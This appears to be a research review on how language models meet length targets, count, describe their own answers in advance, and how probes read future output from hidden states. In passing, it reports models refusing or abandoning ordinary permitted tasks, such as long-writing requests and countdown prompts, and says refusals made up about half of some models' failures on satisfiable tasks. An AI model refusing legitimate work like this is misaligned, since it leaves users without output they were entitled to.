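| Countdown | 74.9% | 4.06 |
| Free draft, then countdown, in one reply | 66.9% | 5.33 |

The countdown produced the most answers of the right length, but its answers were also the worst. It worked better when the model could write about any topic. When asked for a set number of words between 1 and 1,000, GPT-4.1 produced exactly that many 1.9% of the time with a plain request and 94.2% of the time with the countdown.

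The benefit was less clear for OpenAI's o4-mini. On MT-Bench-LI, its share of exact answers rose from 47% to 81%, but its average error also rose, from about 3 words to 29. Xie and Lee found that it sometimes refused the task or stopped after the first few numbers.

Xiao and colleagues used software that paused the model after each sentence and inserted a count of the length so far. With no extra training, Qwen3-8B wrote short biographies with exactly the requested number of sentences 98% of the time, up from 26%. It also came within ten words of its word targets 74% of the time, up from 9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B came close to its token targets more often than before, but its average error grew slightly, so receiving the count is evidently not enough if the model doesn't use it.

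These experiments add a countdown without changing the network, so GPT-4.1 has the same ability to plan with or without it. GPT-4.1 nearly always missed the target without the countdown, and most of those misses must therefore have come from losing count.

The successes are not good evidence of planning either. A model that sees "12" in its text can start to wrap up at that point without having had an ending in mind. The lower quality scores could reflect this improvisation. They could also come from putting a number between every two words, since Yuan and colleagues found that frequent counting disrupted the text and made models stop early. Drafting first restored the quality, but a draft is a plan written out in text, so this result is little evidence of planning in the model's hidden states.

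*Plan-and-Write* (Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag, 2025) tested prompts that had the model number each word of a draft and then rewrite it as ordinary prose. Four of six models came closer to the requested length with this method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average deviation fell to 8.8%, 37.6% lower than with the best plain prompt. The models summarized only one document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

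### Longer answers

The broadest of these tests is LIFEBench. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, gave 26 models 360 tasks in English and Chinese, with ten targets from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese). Each target came in three versions: exactly, at most and at least. For exact targets, the score depends on the deviation *d*, which is the difference between the actual and requested lengths divided by the requested length:

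score = 100 × exp(5*d*) if the text is too short, and 100 × exp(−2*d*) if it is too long

Zhang and colleagues penalize a text that is too short more than one that is too long, because a user can delete the excess. If the request is for 50 words, a 45-word text would score 61 and a 55-word text would score 82.

OpenAI's o3-mini did best on exact targets with an average score of 75.4, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode with 61.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 60.0. The other 23 models scored below 60. But most could stay under a limit. GPT-4o, for example, scored 97.0 on "at most" targets and 49.1 on "exactly" targets. When the target was 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored more than 40 on exact targets.

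Models fail on long texts partly for reasons other than miscounting. When asked for 8,192 words, they refused, stopped early or otherwise avoided the task more than 10% of the time on average. Some could not sustain a text that long. But models also misreported how much they had written, which Zhang and colleagues consider a core problem. In its reasoning traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted an answer, counted the words and tried again, which helped somewhat with short targets but failed with long ones.

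Later results on LIFEBench are hard to compare with the original table. Xie and Lee measured a score of 62.9 for GPT-4.1 with a plain request and 85.9 with the countdown, although the countdown produced exactly the right length only 39% of the time. *Length Value Model* (2026) sets the same targets in tokens instead of words, so its scores are on a different scale.

In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to meet length targets, all under 4,000 words. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the right length raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 53.8 to 70.9. Adding an exercise in which the model had to count the words in its own finished answers raised the score to 80.6.

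The counting exercise alone had almost no effect, moving Qwen2.5-3B from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama-3.2-3B from 40.9 to 40.7. This is evidence against the simplest counting explanation, that a model will hit its targets once it learns to count. But counting a finished text differs from keeping a tally while writing, and a model must also learn to use the tally to decide when to stop.

### How far a model can count silently

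Attention is poorly suited to counting. The weights that an attention layer gives to earlier tokens add up to 1, so blending 50 copies of the same value gives the same result as blending 60. The count affects the result only if the blend also includes something different, such as a marker at the start of the row. Suppose attention spreads evenly over that marker and *n* identical items, so the marker gets a weight of 1/(*n* + 1). Going from 10 items to 11 changes this weight from 0.091 to 0.083, which is easy to detect. Going from 100 to 101 changes it from 0.0099 to 0.0098, which is harder to detect. Real models also have information about position, but they can still have trouble telling large counts apart.

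Dai and Fan (2026) tested how far language models can count, using more than 100 model variants, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. They gave each model a row such as "a, a, a, a" and asked for the number of items. They tested 16 random lengths within a range and moved to longer rows if the error stayed below 5%. Newer models often got further, but every model failed at lengths far below the amount of text it can accept as input.

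The failures were abrupt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave correct answers up to its limit, then jumped to round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far away. Dai and Fan argue that a model that was estimating would get worse gradually. They propose that models represent counts with a limited set of internal states, much as a person counts on their fingers, and start guessing when these run out.

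They looked for these states in Google's Gemma 3 27B, which made its first mistake at 27 items. Up to that point, a direction in its hidden states tracked the count almost linearly, and this pattern broke down at the length where its answers became wrong. Replacing the states with those from a row of a different length changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, this worked when they replaced the states along the whole row, while in late layers replacing the last token's state was enough. Gemma therefore seems to build up the count along the row and move it to the last token before answering.

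The states are not a general-purpose counter. Changing the letter or the separator changed the limit for several models, sometimes even when the number of tokens barely changed. Solving a reasoning or coding problem at the same time also made GPT-5.4 mini count worse, and interfered more than keeping a second count did.

There is good evidence that models keep some limited, fragile internal count. Dai and Fan also say that current models lack open-ended logical ability, but that doesn't follow as easily. With the countdown, GPT-4.1 kept exact counts of up to 1,000 words by writing them down. Reasoning modes, however, brought little or no improvement on the rows of letters, despite using several times as many tokens. This may be because a model counting a row on the page must keep finding its place among identical items, while a model numbering its own words is always at the end of the text.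 Ordinary prose also varies more than a row of a's, which may make it easier for a model to keep its place.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku fits words onto a line

Models can count fairly well without writing out the count when the task is common in their training text. Emails, source code and court rulings often break lines at a fixed width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict the breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters without stating the width, and by the third line the model usually placed the breaks correctly.

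In their main example, the lines are up to 50 characters wide, the current one has reached 42, and the likely next word is "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word needs ten characters, but only eight remain. The model predicts a line break through roughly these steps:

1. The vector for each token contains information about how many characters the token has.
2. Attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, look back to the last line break and the tokens since then. Each head makes a rough estimate, in effect multiplying the number of tokens by about four characters and correcting for unusually long or short ones. Adding the estimates of several heads gives a much better count.
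3. At each line break, the model records the length of the line that has just ended, which shows how wide the lines are.
4. Other heads compare the current count with that width. Each one responds most strongly at a different distance from the edge, and together they give the number of characters remaining.
5. In later layers, the model combines this number with the length of the word it is about to write. If the word is too long, the line break becomes more probable and the word less so.

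The model's hidden states for different character counts lie along a twisting curve in about six dimensions. An attention head can rotate this curve so that a count of 45, for example, aligns with a line width of 50, and the match is strongest when the edge is near. If the model stored the count as a single number that grew with each character, the head could only multiply it by the width, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking near the edge.

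Interventions support this account. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state that represents the count with the average for another count, and this changed whether the model broke the line. They also found that inserting certain characters could create a kind of optical illusion. In listings of changes to code, "@@" can mark a new place to start counting from. When they inserted it into their prose example, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the break reliably. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

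The mechanism also has a limited range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) finds that another model's hidden states follow a helix fairly well for counts from 20 to 150 characters, with an R² of 0.69 (1 would be a perfect fit), but R² drops to 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that bigger models are not automatically better at the task. Each line break restarts the count, so a model rarely has to count very far.

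This task also involves a little planning. In the example, a representation of "aluminum" was one of the two main inputs to the feature that predicts the line break. So a word the model has not yet written influences the token before it, as "accountant" influences "an". The evidence is weaker here, because Gurnee and colleagues inferred the word's role from a map of how the model's features affect one another. Their interventions changed the counts rather than the representation of the word. The model seems to work from the most likely next word, and they found no sign that it adds up the probabilities of all the words that would not fit, as an ideal predictor would.

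### What a missed length shows

A model that writes 46 words when asked for 50 has most likely lost count. A person might also know exactly what to say and still be four words off. Repeating the request with a running count is a simple way to check. If the error disappears, the model had lost track of the length, and the original miss is very weak evidence against planning.

A seven-line poem that has nothing left to say after the fifth line, or a 1,000-word essay that spends 900 words on the first of three points, would suggest more strongly than a wrong length alone that the model did not fit its material to the space. Compliance scores alone cannot identify such cases, because they record only the final length. A model that misses the target may also have had some information about length when it started. Zhang, Du and colleagues could partly predict an answer's length from the hidden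 state at its first token, though that state may only carry forward the number in the request.

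## Tests that ask the model to describe its own answer in advance

A request might ask for a poem about a harbour without setting a length, and require the answer to begin by stating the number of lines. The model then has to supply the number itself. A person with a finished draft would count the lines, write "Twelve lines" and copy the draft out. A model can get the same result in easier ways, so a correct count doesn't show that it had a finished draft.

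These tests impose *self-referential constraints*, which require the output to state or satisfy some property of itself. A few are trivial to satisfy, others require searching for an answer that fits, and some have no solution, so a test's results depend heavily on its wording.

### Sentences that count themselves

If N is replaced by a single word in "This sentence contains exactly N words", only "six" makes the sentence true, because the other five words are fixed. A model has written four words when it reaches the number. To answer correctly, it has to count two words it hasn't written yet, the number itself and "words", which requires only a little foresight.

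"This sentence has N letters" is harder, because the name of the number adds to the total. The other words have 22 letters, so the number must equal 22 plus the number of letters in its own name. The only solutions are "thirty-one", which has nine letters, and "thirty-three", which has eleven.

One way to find these answers is to guess a number, count the letters in the sentence, and replace the guess with the count. With "thirty", the sentence has 28 letters. Changing the number to "twenty-eight" gives 33 letters, and changing it to "thirty-three" gives 33 again, so the sentence is now correct. From any starting number below a hundred, this method reaches one of the two answers in at most three replacements. A model can't replace the number once it has written it, so it has to search inside its layers beforehand, search in a reasoning trace, or remember the answer from its training text.

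Small changes in wording make a big difference. The problem almost disappears if the number is written in digits. "This sentence has 22 letters" is true because digits aren't letters, so the total stays at 22 whatever the number is. But "This phrase has N letters" has no solution with the number spelled out, because the other words have 20 letters and no number is exactly 20 more than the count of letters in its name. A model that has already written "This phrase has" must find some other way to end the sentence.

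The same difficulty comes up in translation. *Counting What You Have Not Yet Said* (2026), a preprint, discusses the Italian line "Solo 3 parole: non sei solo", which a model translated as "Just 3 words: you are not alone". The Italian has three words after the colon and the English has four. A human translator would probably notice the mismatch after finishing and change the number. A model that translates from left to right has to write the number before it writes the words being counted.

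Artificial Analysis' *Basis Eval* shows several unnamed models' answers when asked how many words their response contains. The easiest correct answer is "One," but none of the models shown gave it. One model correctly wrote "This response contains five words." Another wrote only "Four." A third claimed 12 words in a ten-word sentence. Another tried many sentences, counting each, and settled on "There are seven words in this response," which is true of that sentence but not of the very long answer containing it.

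### Commit first, comply later

In the harbour poem, every forward pass after "Twelve lines" receives those words as input, so they work much like a user's request for twelve lines. The model can write the first line without having planned the last, keep count, and stop after the twelfth. In that case, the poem matches the stated number even though there was never a draft. The model may have produced the number only because many poems have twelve lines, or by a random draw, as with "Three short words".

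Researchers could check for this by stopping the model after "Twelve lines", replacing "Twelve" with "Nine", and letting it continue. If it then writes a good nine-line poem, the written number is enough to set the length, and the original match is weak evidence of a draft. That result wouldn't rule out a draft, since a poet with twelve lines in mind could also cut them to nine. If the model writes twelve lines anyway, something other than the written number must be setting the length.

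A wrong answer is no easier to interpret, because a model that announces twelve lines and writes eleven may simply have lost count.

### A design that separates the explanations

Three changes to the test would help. The first is to ask for the number at the end instead of the beginning, so that the model can count text it has already written. The second is to use a task with only one right answer, so that the model can't add or drop words to match its number. For example, the model could state how many words a paragraph will have without its adjectives, then copy the paragraph without them. The third is to allow or forbid a reasoning trace, in which the model could write a draft and count its words.

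Combining these gives eight versions of the test. The pattern of results across them is much more informative than any single score. In the table, the model has no reasoning trace unless noted.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Wrong even when the number comes last | The model miscounts or misunderstands the task |
| With fixed content, right when the number comes last but wrong when it comes first | The model can count a finished answer but can't report its length beforehand |
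| With the number first, right when content is free but wrong when it is fixed | The model commits to a number and then complies |
| Right when the number comes first and the content is fixed | The model has information about the length of its answer before it starts |
| Wrong without a reasoning trace, right with one | The model drafts the answer in writing and counts the draft |

The fourth row is the most interesting, but the content has to be new. A model asked to list the planets can say "eight" because it has read the number many times. Even with a new paragraph, the model might count the original words and subtract the adjectives without representing the shortened text. It would still have information about an answer it hasn't written, but it would not be planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, which requires the representation to affect the words that follow.

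Another way around the problem is to keep the prediction and the answer in separate conversations. The model predicts something about how it would answer a question. Then a fresh copy answers that question without seeing the prediction, so the prediction can't act as an instruction.

These tests have drawbacks too. With random sampling, even a perfect predictor will sometimes be wrong, though greedy decoding mostly avoids that. More fundamentally, asking a model about its answer may make it work out something it would not normally work out before writing. Success then shows only that the model can look ahead when asked, not that it usually does.

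The main published tests each cover only part of this design.

### An early test of self-reference

In *I am a Strange Dataset*, Thrush, Moore and colleagues (2024) tested models on 200 pairs of self-referential statements that experts wrote by hand. The two statements in a pair start the same way and end differently. For example, one pair begins "The number of words in this sentence is" and ends with "eight" or "nine". The beginning has eight words and the ending adds one more, so "nine" is right. Every false ending would be true if the statement referred only to its beginning, so a model that considers only the text so far will tend to choose wrongly.

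In one version, Thrush and colleagues checked which ending a model assigned the higher probability. In others, they asked it to judge whether a complete statement was true. Guessing would score 50%. Open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters scored between 52.5% and 57% at choosing the ending, which is within the margin of error of chance. Only GPT-4 clearly beat chance on every measure they could apply to it, scoring 59% to 66% at judging statements. People without special training scored 89% to 93%.

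The models probably struggled mainly with the counting, spelling and grammar in these examples, rather than with self-reference. In a control experiment, Thrush and colleagues rewrote 95 of the examples so that each statement described "the following sentence" instead of itself. Most models did about as badly as before. GPT-4 improved by between 1 and 12 points depending on the measure, and only the largest gain was clearly beyond chance, so self-reference probably added some difficulty for GPT-4.

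The dataset also requires very little foresight. In the word-count example, the model only has to allow for one more word. The scores date from January 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

### A text that states its own word count

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports the most extensive recent results. Her benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, gives a model a topic to write about and one to twelve constraints to satisfy. She tested 15 models on 36 types of constraint, and programs rather than a language model judge made all 369,753 checks.

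One of Vasileva's constraints, M2, requires the text to include the sentence "This text contains exactly N words", with N in digits and equal to the real total. Models passed 22% of the time when this was the only constraint, 13% across all tests that included it, and 7.6% with eight or more constraints. By comparison, they included a list of required words 98% of the time when that was the only constraint. Many of the M2 failures were near misses. Vasileva gave partial credit for getting close, and the average partial score was 34 points above the pass rate.

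Individual models differ widely from the 22% average. GPT-5.5 passed 98.4% of all tests with a single constraint. If the 36 constraints came up equally often, it must have passed M2 at least about 42% of the time, even if all its failures were on M2. Whatever makes the task hard for most of these models therefore does not affect all autoregressive models equally.

However, M2 is not a clean test of planning, because the model chooses the number and can put the sentence anywhere. If it puts the sentence at the end, it only has to count the words it has already written and add six. If it puts the sentence first, it can commit to a number and then write to match it. It could also write only "This text contains exactly 6 words", which satisfies the constraint but ignores the topic. Some of the models also reasoned in writing before they answered. The 22% therefore combines results from several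 rows of the table above, and we can't tell from a pass which row applies.

#### Many constraints at once

Vasileva's main finding concerns what happens as constraints accumulate. On average, a model's chance of satisfying any given constraint is about

72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

where *k* is the number of constraints. At eight constraints this comes to 41%, but models satisfied all eight together only 5.7% of the time, because one failure is enough to spoil an answer. GPT-5.5 did best. It satisfied every constraint in at least half of its answers until there were seven of them. For 12 of the 15 models, the success rate fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

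Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, except when two constraints depended on the same thing, such as the number of sentences. Vasileva concludes that pairs of constraints seldom interfere with each other and that adding constraints mostly gives a model more chances to fail. The averages are also low partly because they pool weak models with strong ones. When given eight constraints, GPT-5.5 still satisfied 80% of the individual constraints.

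She then tried to prevent the collapse by instructing three models to plan before answering. For comparison, she gave the same models prompts of equal length without those instructions. Planning made no consistent difference. Her fitted curves are 93.0% × 0.948^(*k* − 1) without a plan and 90.2% × 0.952^(*k* − 1) with one, and both give about 64% at eight constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed the planning instructions only 56% of the time, but the other two models always followed them, so failure to follow the instructions doesn't explain the result.

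When models got a second pass to check and revise their answers, they could handle one or two more constraints before their accuracy collapsed. The share of fully correct answers rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus. Giving three other models five attempts also let them handle one or two more constraints. This raised the success rate by 22 to 24 points at best, whereas five independent attempts should have raised it by more than 50, so the models evidently tended to repeat the same mistakes.

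These results make sense if most of the trouble is in carrying out a plan. A plan written in advance can include "use 50 words", but the model still has to keep count as it writes. On a second pass, it can find that the text has 48 words and change the number. The experiments don't show this for M2 specifically, though, because Vasileva reports the effects for all constraints together. They also test written plans, not hidden states.

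#### Problems with the scores

Some of the M2 failures may come from the way responses were scored. Vasileva told models to put the final answer between special tags and scored only the text inside them. When a model left the tags out, she scored the whole response, including any reasoning, which would inflate a word count. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags only 47% of the time, Kimi K2.6 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73%.

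Most models also had a limit of 4,096 tokens for reasoning and answer combined. Raising the limit to 16,384 moved Claude 4.7 Opus from tenth place to second, so the limit probably lowered other reasoning models' scores as well. Refusals also counted as failures, and they made up about half of the failures of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on satisfiable tasks.

The checking programs also had errors. An audit of an earlier version with 30 constraints found that about 10% of the recorded failures were questionable, though it found no errors in the M2 checker itself. A later review found that the software sometimes extracted the wrong part of a response before checking it, which affected at least 7,581 results. Vasileva fixed that problem and rescored the answers before her final analysis. The M2 pass rate is therefore best read as a low estimate of what these models can do.

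### Predicting an answer written separately

*Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling* (2023), an early study of length prediction, told models to estimate the length of an answer and then write it. It concluded that models have "an overall understanding of the entire response" before they start. But the estimate and the answer were part of the same reply, so a model could have picked a plausible length and then written an answer to fit it.

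In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoided this by comparing each estimate with an answer that the model wrote separately. Estimated and actual lengths had almost no correlation for base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and most of the instruction-trained models did only slightly better. Yet probes trained on the same models' hidden states predicted the lengths well. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models have limited awareness of information in their own hidden states.

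That comparison is a little unfair because the probes were trained on many examples of actual lengths, while the models had to estimate without that training. A person who has never timed their own speeches may also estimate badly, even with the whole speech in mind. The gap does show that a bad estimate is weak evidence that a model lacks the information, but it doesn't show that the models used the information.

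Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked 15 models to predict other properties of their answers. The name comes from the fact that a model can't run a copy of itself to see what it would say. There were three tests:

- In the association test, a model listed five words that it associated with a target word. In another session, it had to say which of several words had been on the list. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 63% of the time.
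- In the restriction test, a model predicted whether it would answer each of about 1,000 questions, some of them dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. Most models' errors went in one direction: they predicted a refusal and then answered.
- In the difficulty test, a model ranked four exam questions by how hard it would find them, judged by whether it got them right and then by how many tokens it used. Larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%.

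Ezra and colleagues say that guessing would score 50% in every test. By that standard the models did badly, and the best, o4-mini, scored 73% overall. The association result is even worse than the 50% baseline suggests, because most candidate words had not been on the models' lists, so a model that always said "no" would have scored above 50%. But some of the errors are not failures of self-knowledge. Ezra and colleagues counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and they used each model's default settings, under which a model may list different words each time it receives the same request.

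On difficulty, four reasoning models did no better than four comparable models without reasoning (an average of 68.3% against 68.7%), although they were better at answering the questions themselves. Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a question that it would probably get wrong. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they could answer. One small Llama model proposed "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might choose Berlin.

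None of these tests measures planning very directly. A model could predict a refusal from general knowledge of what chatbots refuse, and it could fail to predict its word associations while still planning the sentence it is about to write.

### Do models have inside information about themselves?

A model that correctly predicts its own answer might be drawing on something in its network that no outsider can see, or it might be reasoning about itself as it would about any other chatbot. To distinguish these explanations, Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first model's behavior from examples. The first model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the second did.

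Some of the questions concerned the text of an answer. In one example, the model had to continue a story about the ghost of an old beggar and, separately, name the second character in the continuation's text. It answered "h", which would be right for any continuation that begins with "The". The model can predict this character by doing its usual next-token calculation in response to a different prompt, so the question tests self-prediction but requires no information about the rest of the story.

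Researchers also disagree about what the advantage means. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes other researchers' objection that a model predicts models better the more similar they are to it, and it is most similar to itself. These researchers found no further advantage after accounting for similarity. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts. But he does not think these results show that a model examines its own processing.

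*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on such inside access mixed. It cites a study by Song and colleagues that asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their answers with the probabilities they gave those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing foresight in *Me, Myself, and π*. They gave models creative writing prompts and asked them to name the first, second or third word of the answer they would give. They did not let the models reason first, and they used greedy decoding so that the real answers would not vary at random. Accuracy ranged from 38% for Hermes 4 405B to 60% for Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models were not always more accurate, as GPT-4o scored 56% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 43%.

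Naming the third word in advance is hard because the model has to account for two words that it never writes. Naming the first is ordinary next-token prediction, but the published scores combine all three positions. If the positions came up equally often, a model that always got the first word right could score 60% overall by getting each of the other two right 40% of the time. It could score 40% overall by getting them right only 10% of the time. Separate scores for each position would show how well the model predicts the later words.

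Naphade and colleagues also found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, on average across their four tasks, though the objection about similarity applies here too. Another of their experiments suggests a simple source for this self-knowledge. After they trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words, the model became better at predicting its first words, even though its training included no questions about itself. It had learned to connect each question with a word and could use that connection when asked about its own behavior. A model could learn this without forming any plan as it writes.

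The researchers gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas with two options and recorded the probabilities it assigned to each option after reasoning in writing. They then asked it, without letting it reason first, either to answer immediately or to predict what it would conclude after reasoning. The predictions were much closer than the immediate answers to the conclusions it reached after reasoning. So the model had some information about what it would conclude before it wrote any reasoning.

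That information may be quite general. Suppose a model's immediate answer gives one option a probability of 95%, and after reasoning this falls to 70%. The model could predict 60%, which is much closer than 95%, by applying a general rule that reasoning usually lowers its confidence, without predicting any of the arguments. Asking models to also predict which consideration will change their answer would be a harder test.

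If models mostly lack practice at describing themselves, training should help. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that ordinary training does not show models their own internal states, so they have little opportunity to learn to report them. He trained open models to answer checkable questions about those states. Some questions asked which word the model had ranked third most likely at a given point in a text. Others asked which of the model's *experts*, specialised subnetworks that each process only some of the tokens, had ranked highest in a particular layer. One of the models has 256 experts per layer, so guessing would almost never work. The models learned to answer these questions without losing other abilities.

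Geiping's questions concern text that the model has already processed, so they don't test foresight directly. They do weaken the argument that a model has no plan if it can't describe one. An accurate description wouldn't settle whether the model has a plan either. Geiping cites the concern that a model might report a state correctly by working out the same information separately, so that the report doesn't depend on the state. A model could then correctly say that its poem will end with "harbour" even if the representation behind that statement has no influence on the poem.

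## Reading future output from a model's internal states

A model's hidden states may contain information about its next answer even when the model can't describe that answer. To look for this information, researchers record the hidden states as the model reads a prompt, then train probes to predict what it goes on to write. Such probes can predict the next few words, the length of an answer, the animal in a story and, to some extent, whether a program will pass its tests. Hidden states clearly contain information about later text, but it is much less clear that this information amounts to a plan, because much of the later text is predictable from the prompt alone.

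### Training and scoring a probe

A *linear* probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Suppose a probe predicts the length of the coming answer in tokens, and the hidden state has just three numbers, 2, −1 and 3. With weights of 10, 5 and 20 and a constant of 40, the probe would predict 20 − 5 + 60 + 40 = 115 tokens. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the probe's errors and leaves the language model unchanged.

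Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, used linear probes to predict the length of an answer from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average error was 42 tokens. Whether that is good depends on how much the answers vary, since anyone could guess the length if all the answers were about equally long. Merzouk and colleagues therefore compared the probe with other predictors:

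| How to predict the length | Average error, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Give the median length for every question | 58.7 |
| Use the length and vocabulary of the question | 50.5 |
| Use the linear probe | 42.3 |
| Take the median of nine other answers to the same question | 34.8 |

Predictions from the question's length and vocabulary alone achieve about half of the probe's improvement over the median. Much of the probe's success may therefore come from fairly obvious properties of the question, and a better analysis of the text might give more accurate predictions. The last row gives an idea of the unavoidable error. The model samples its tokens, so its answers to the same question differ in length, and no method that uses only the question could predict every length exactly.

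Across all 14 combinations of a model and a set of ordinary questions, the probe's error was 57% to 88% of the median's error.

Another common check is to shuffle the lengths in the training data so that they no longer match the hidden states. Merzouk and colleagues did this with a probe that predicts how many tokens remain at each point in an answer. Shuffling raised the probe's error from 34.5 tokens to more than 66, close to the 70.2 from always guessing the same number. The real probe's accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states, but we can't tell from this check whether they contain anything beyond clues from the text.

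### The next few words

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single hidden state contains information about tokens beyond the next one. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The state at "in" has to favour "New", but it might also contain information about "York".

Linear probes on a middle layer predicted the token after next about 25% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from statistics on pairs of tokens. Pal and colleagues got better results by using GPT-J itself to decode the hidden state. They copied the state into the model while it processed an unrelated prompt and let it continue from there. Using an artificial ten-token prompt optimised for this purpose raised accuracy to more than 48%.

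That figure depends partly on how the test was set up. To test for "York", the researchers put "New" into the text first, so the copied state only had to help the model continue from "New". They also tested only places where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token of the original text, which probably favours easy passages. Accuracy was 26% when the model's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and 95% when its confidence was above 90%.

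Accuracy was similar or slightly lower for names like New York City, so the effect was not limited to them. The token after next was easiest to decode from the middle layers, and the next token from the last. This makes sense if the final layers mostly convert the hidden state into a prediction of the next token.

### Properties of a whole answer

Dong and colleagues, whose comparison of probes with models' own length estimates came up earlier, looked much further ahead. They trained probes on states at the end of the prompt to predict six properties of the answer:

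- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which animal appears in a story
- which option the model picks after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question is correct
- whether it correctly accepts or rejects a factual statement

In the story task, the model received an opening such as "Once upon a time, there was a big car named Dependable" and had to add a sentence with a new animal. One model introduced "a chatty parrot". Before the model had written anything, the probe had to pick which of four animals it would introduce.

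The probes beat chance on all six properties. They were neural networks with one hidden layer, so they could compute slightly more of the prediction themselves than linear probes could. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Dong and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual lengths (1 would be a perfect ordering). It fell to 0.64 when they trained the probe on one collection of requests and tested it on another. The corresponding correlations for the base version of the model were 0.57 and 0.30. Within each model family, larger models' answers were easier to predict.

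Most of these properties have explanations that don't involve planning. A question about why oceans matter invites a longer answer than a question about a capital city. A probe can predict mistakes by detecting hard questions. The model may recognise the right option while reading a multiple-choice question, without having worked out any of the explanation. The choice of animal is the most interesting case because the opening sentence usually leaves it open.

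Dong and colleagues also applied the probes at later points in the answer. Accuracy was high at the start, lower in the middle and high again near the end. They suggest that a model begins with an overview of the answer, then concentrates on the next few tokens, and finally returns to the overview. But they had trained these probes on states from the end of the prompt. The same information may take a different form in the middle of an answer, and these probes would then miss it. Training new probes on states from the middle would help determine which explanation is right.

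### How much is left to write

If a model's hidden states contain an estimate of the answer's length, the model might also update that estimate while writing. To test this, Merzouk and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the number of tokens remaining. The first, a countdown, starts from the probe's estimate at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token. The second uses a new probe to predict the number from the hidden states at every token.

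For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the average error was 44.0 tokens for the countdown and 36.6 for the new probe. Across 20 combinations of models and tasks, the new probe was clearly better in 13, about equal in two and worse in five. Hidden states in the middle of an answer therefore usually add information that the original estimate lacked. This may be partly because the text so far, such as the phrase "so the total is", shows that the answer is nearly finished.

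Merzouk and colleagues found 55 instances of "Wait", a word that often introduces a retraction, in answers by Qwen3-4B. The predicted number of remaining tokens rose by 73 on average at "Wait", compared with a fall of 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. In one long answer, the prediction rose from 71 to 277 tokens, though about 800 actually remained.

This jump in the estimate is only weak evidence that the model realised it had more work to do. The researchers measured it after the model had processed "Wait" as input. A probe could learn that answers containing this word tend to continue for a while, just as a person could. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may be responding to the word itself. The estimate would have to rise at the token before "Wait" to show that the model changed course before writing it.

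The length results also leave out every answer that reached the 1,024-token limit. For Llama-3.1-8B, this removed almost none of the GSM8K answers but about a third of those in OpenThoughts, whose problems call for long reasoning.

### Whether a code edit will work

Coding agents are language models that work in steps. In each step, the model writes a response, runs a tool such as an editor or a test, and reads the result. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded hidden states from two open models over 22,714 runs. Linear probes on these states predicted whether the code passed its tests at that moment or would pass them up to 50 steps later.

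They measured accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. For one of the models, Laguna-XS.2, the results on two benchmarks were roughly as follows:

| When the probe predicts the test result | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 steps ahead | 0.55 | 0.65 |
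| 50 steps ahead | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues call the first 25 steps or so the agent's "latent programming horizon" and describe the representations as running ahead of its edits. That seems too strong, because they label each step with the test result of the most recent edit, and the median run has only two edits in about 52 steps. The code 25 steps later is often the same as the current code, so a probe that detects whether the current code works would also predict the later result. A better test would check whether the probe improves on a baseline that carries the current test result forward.

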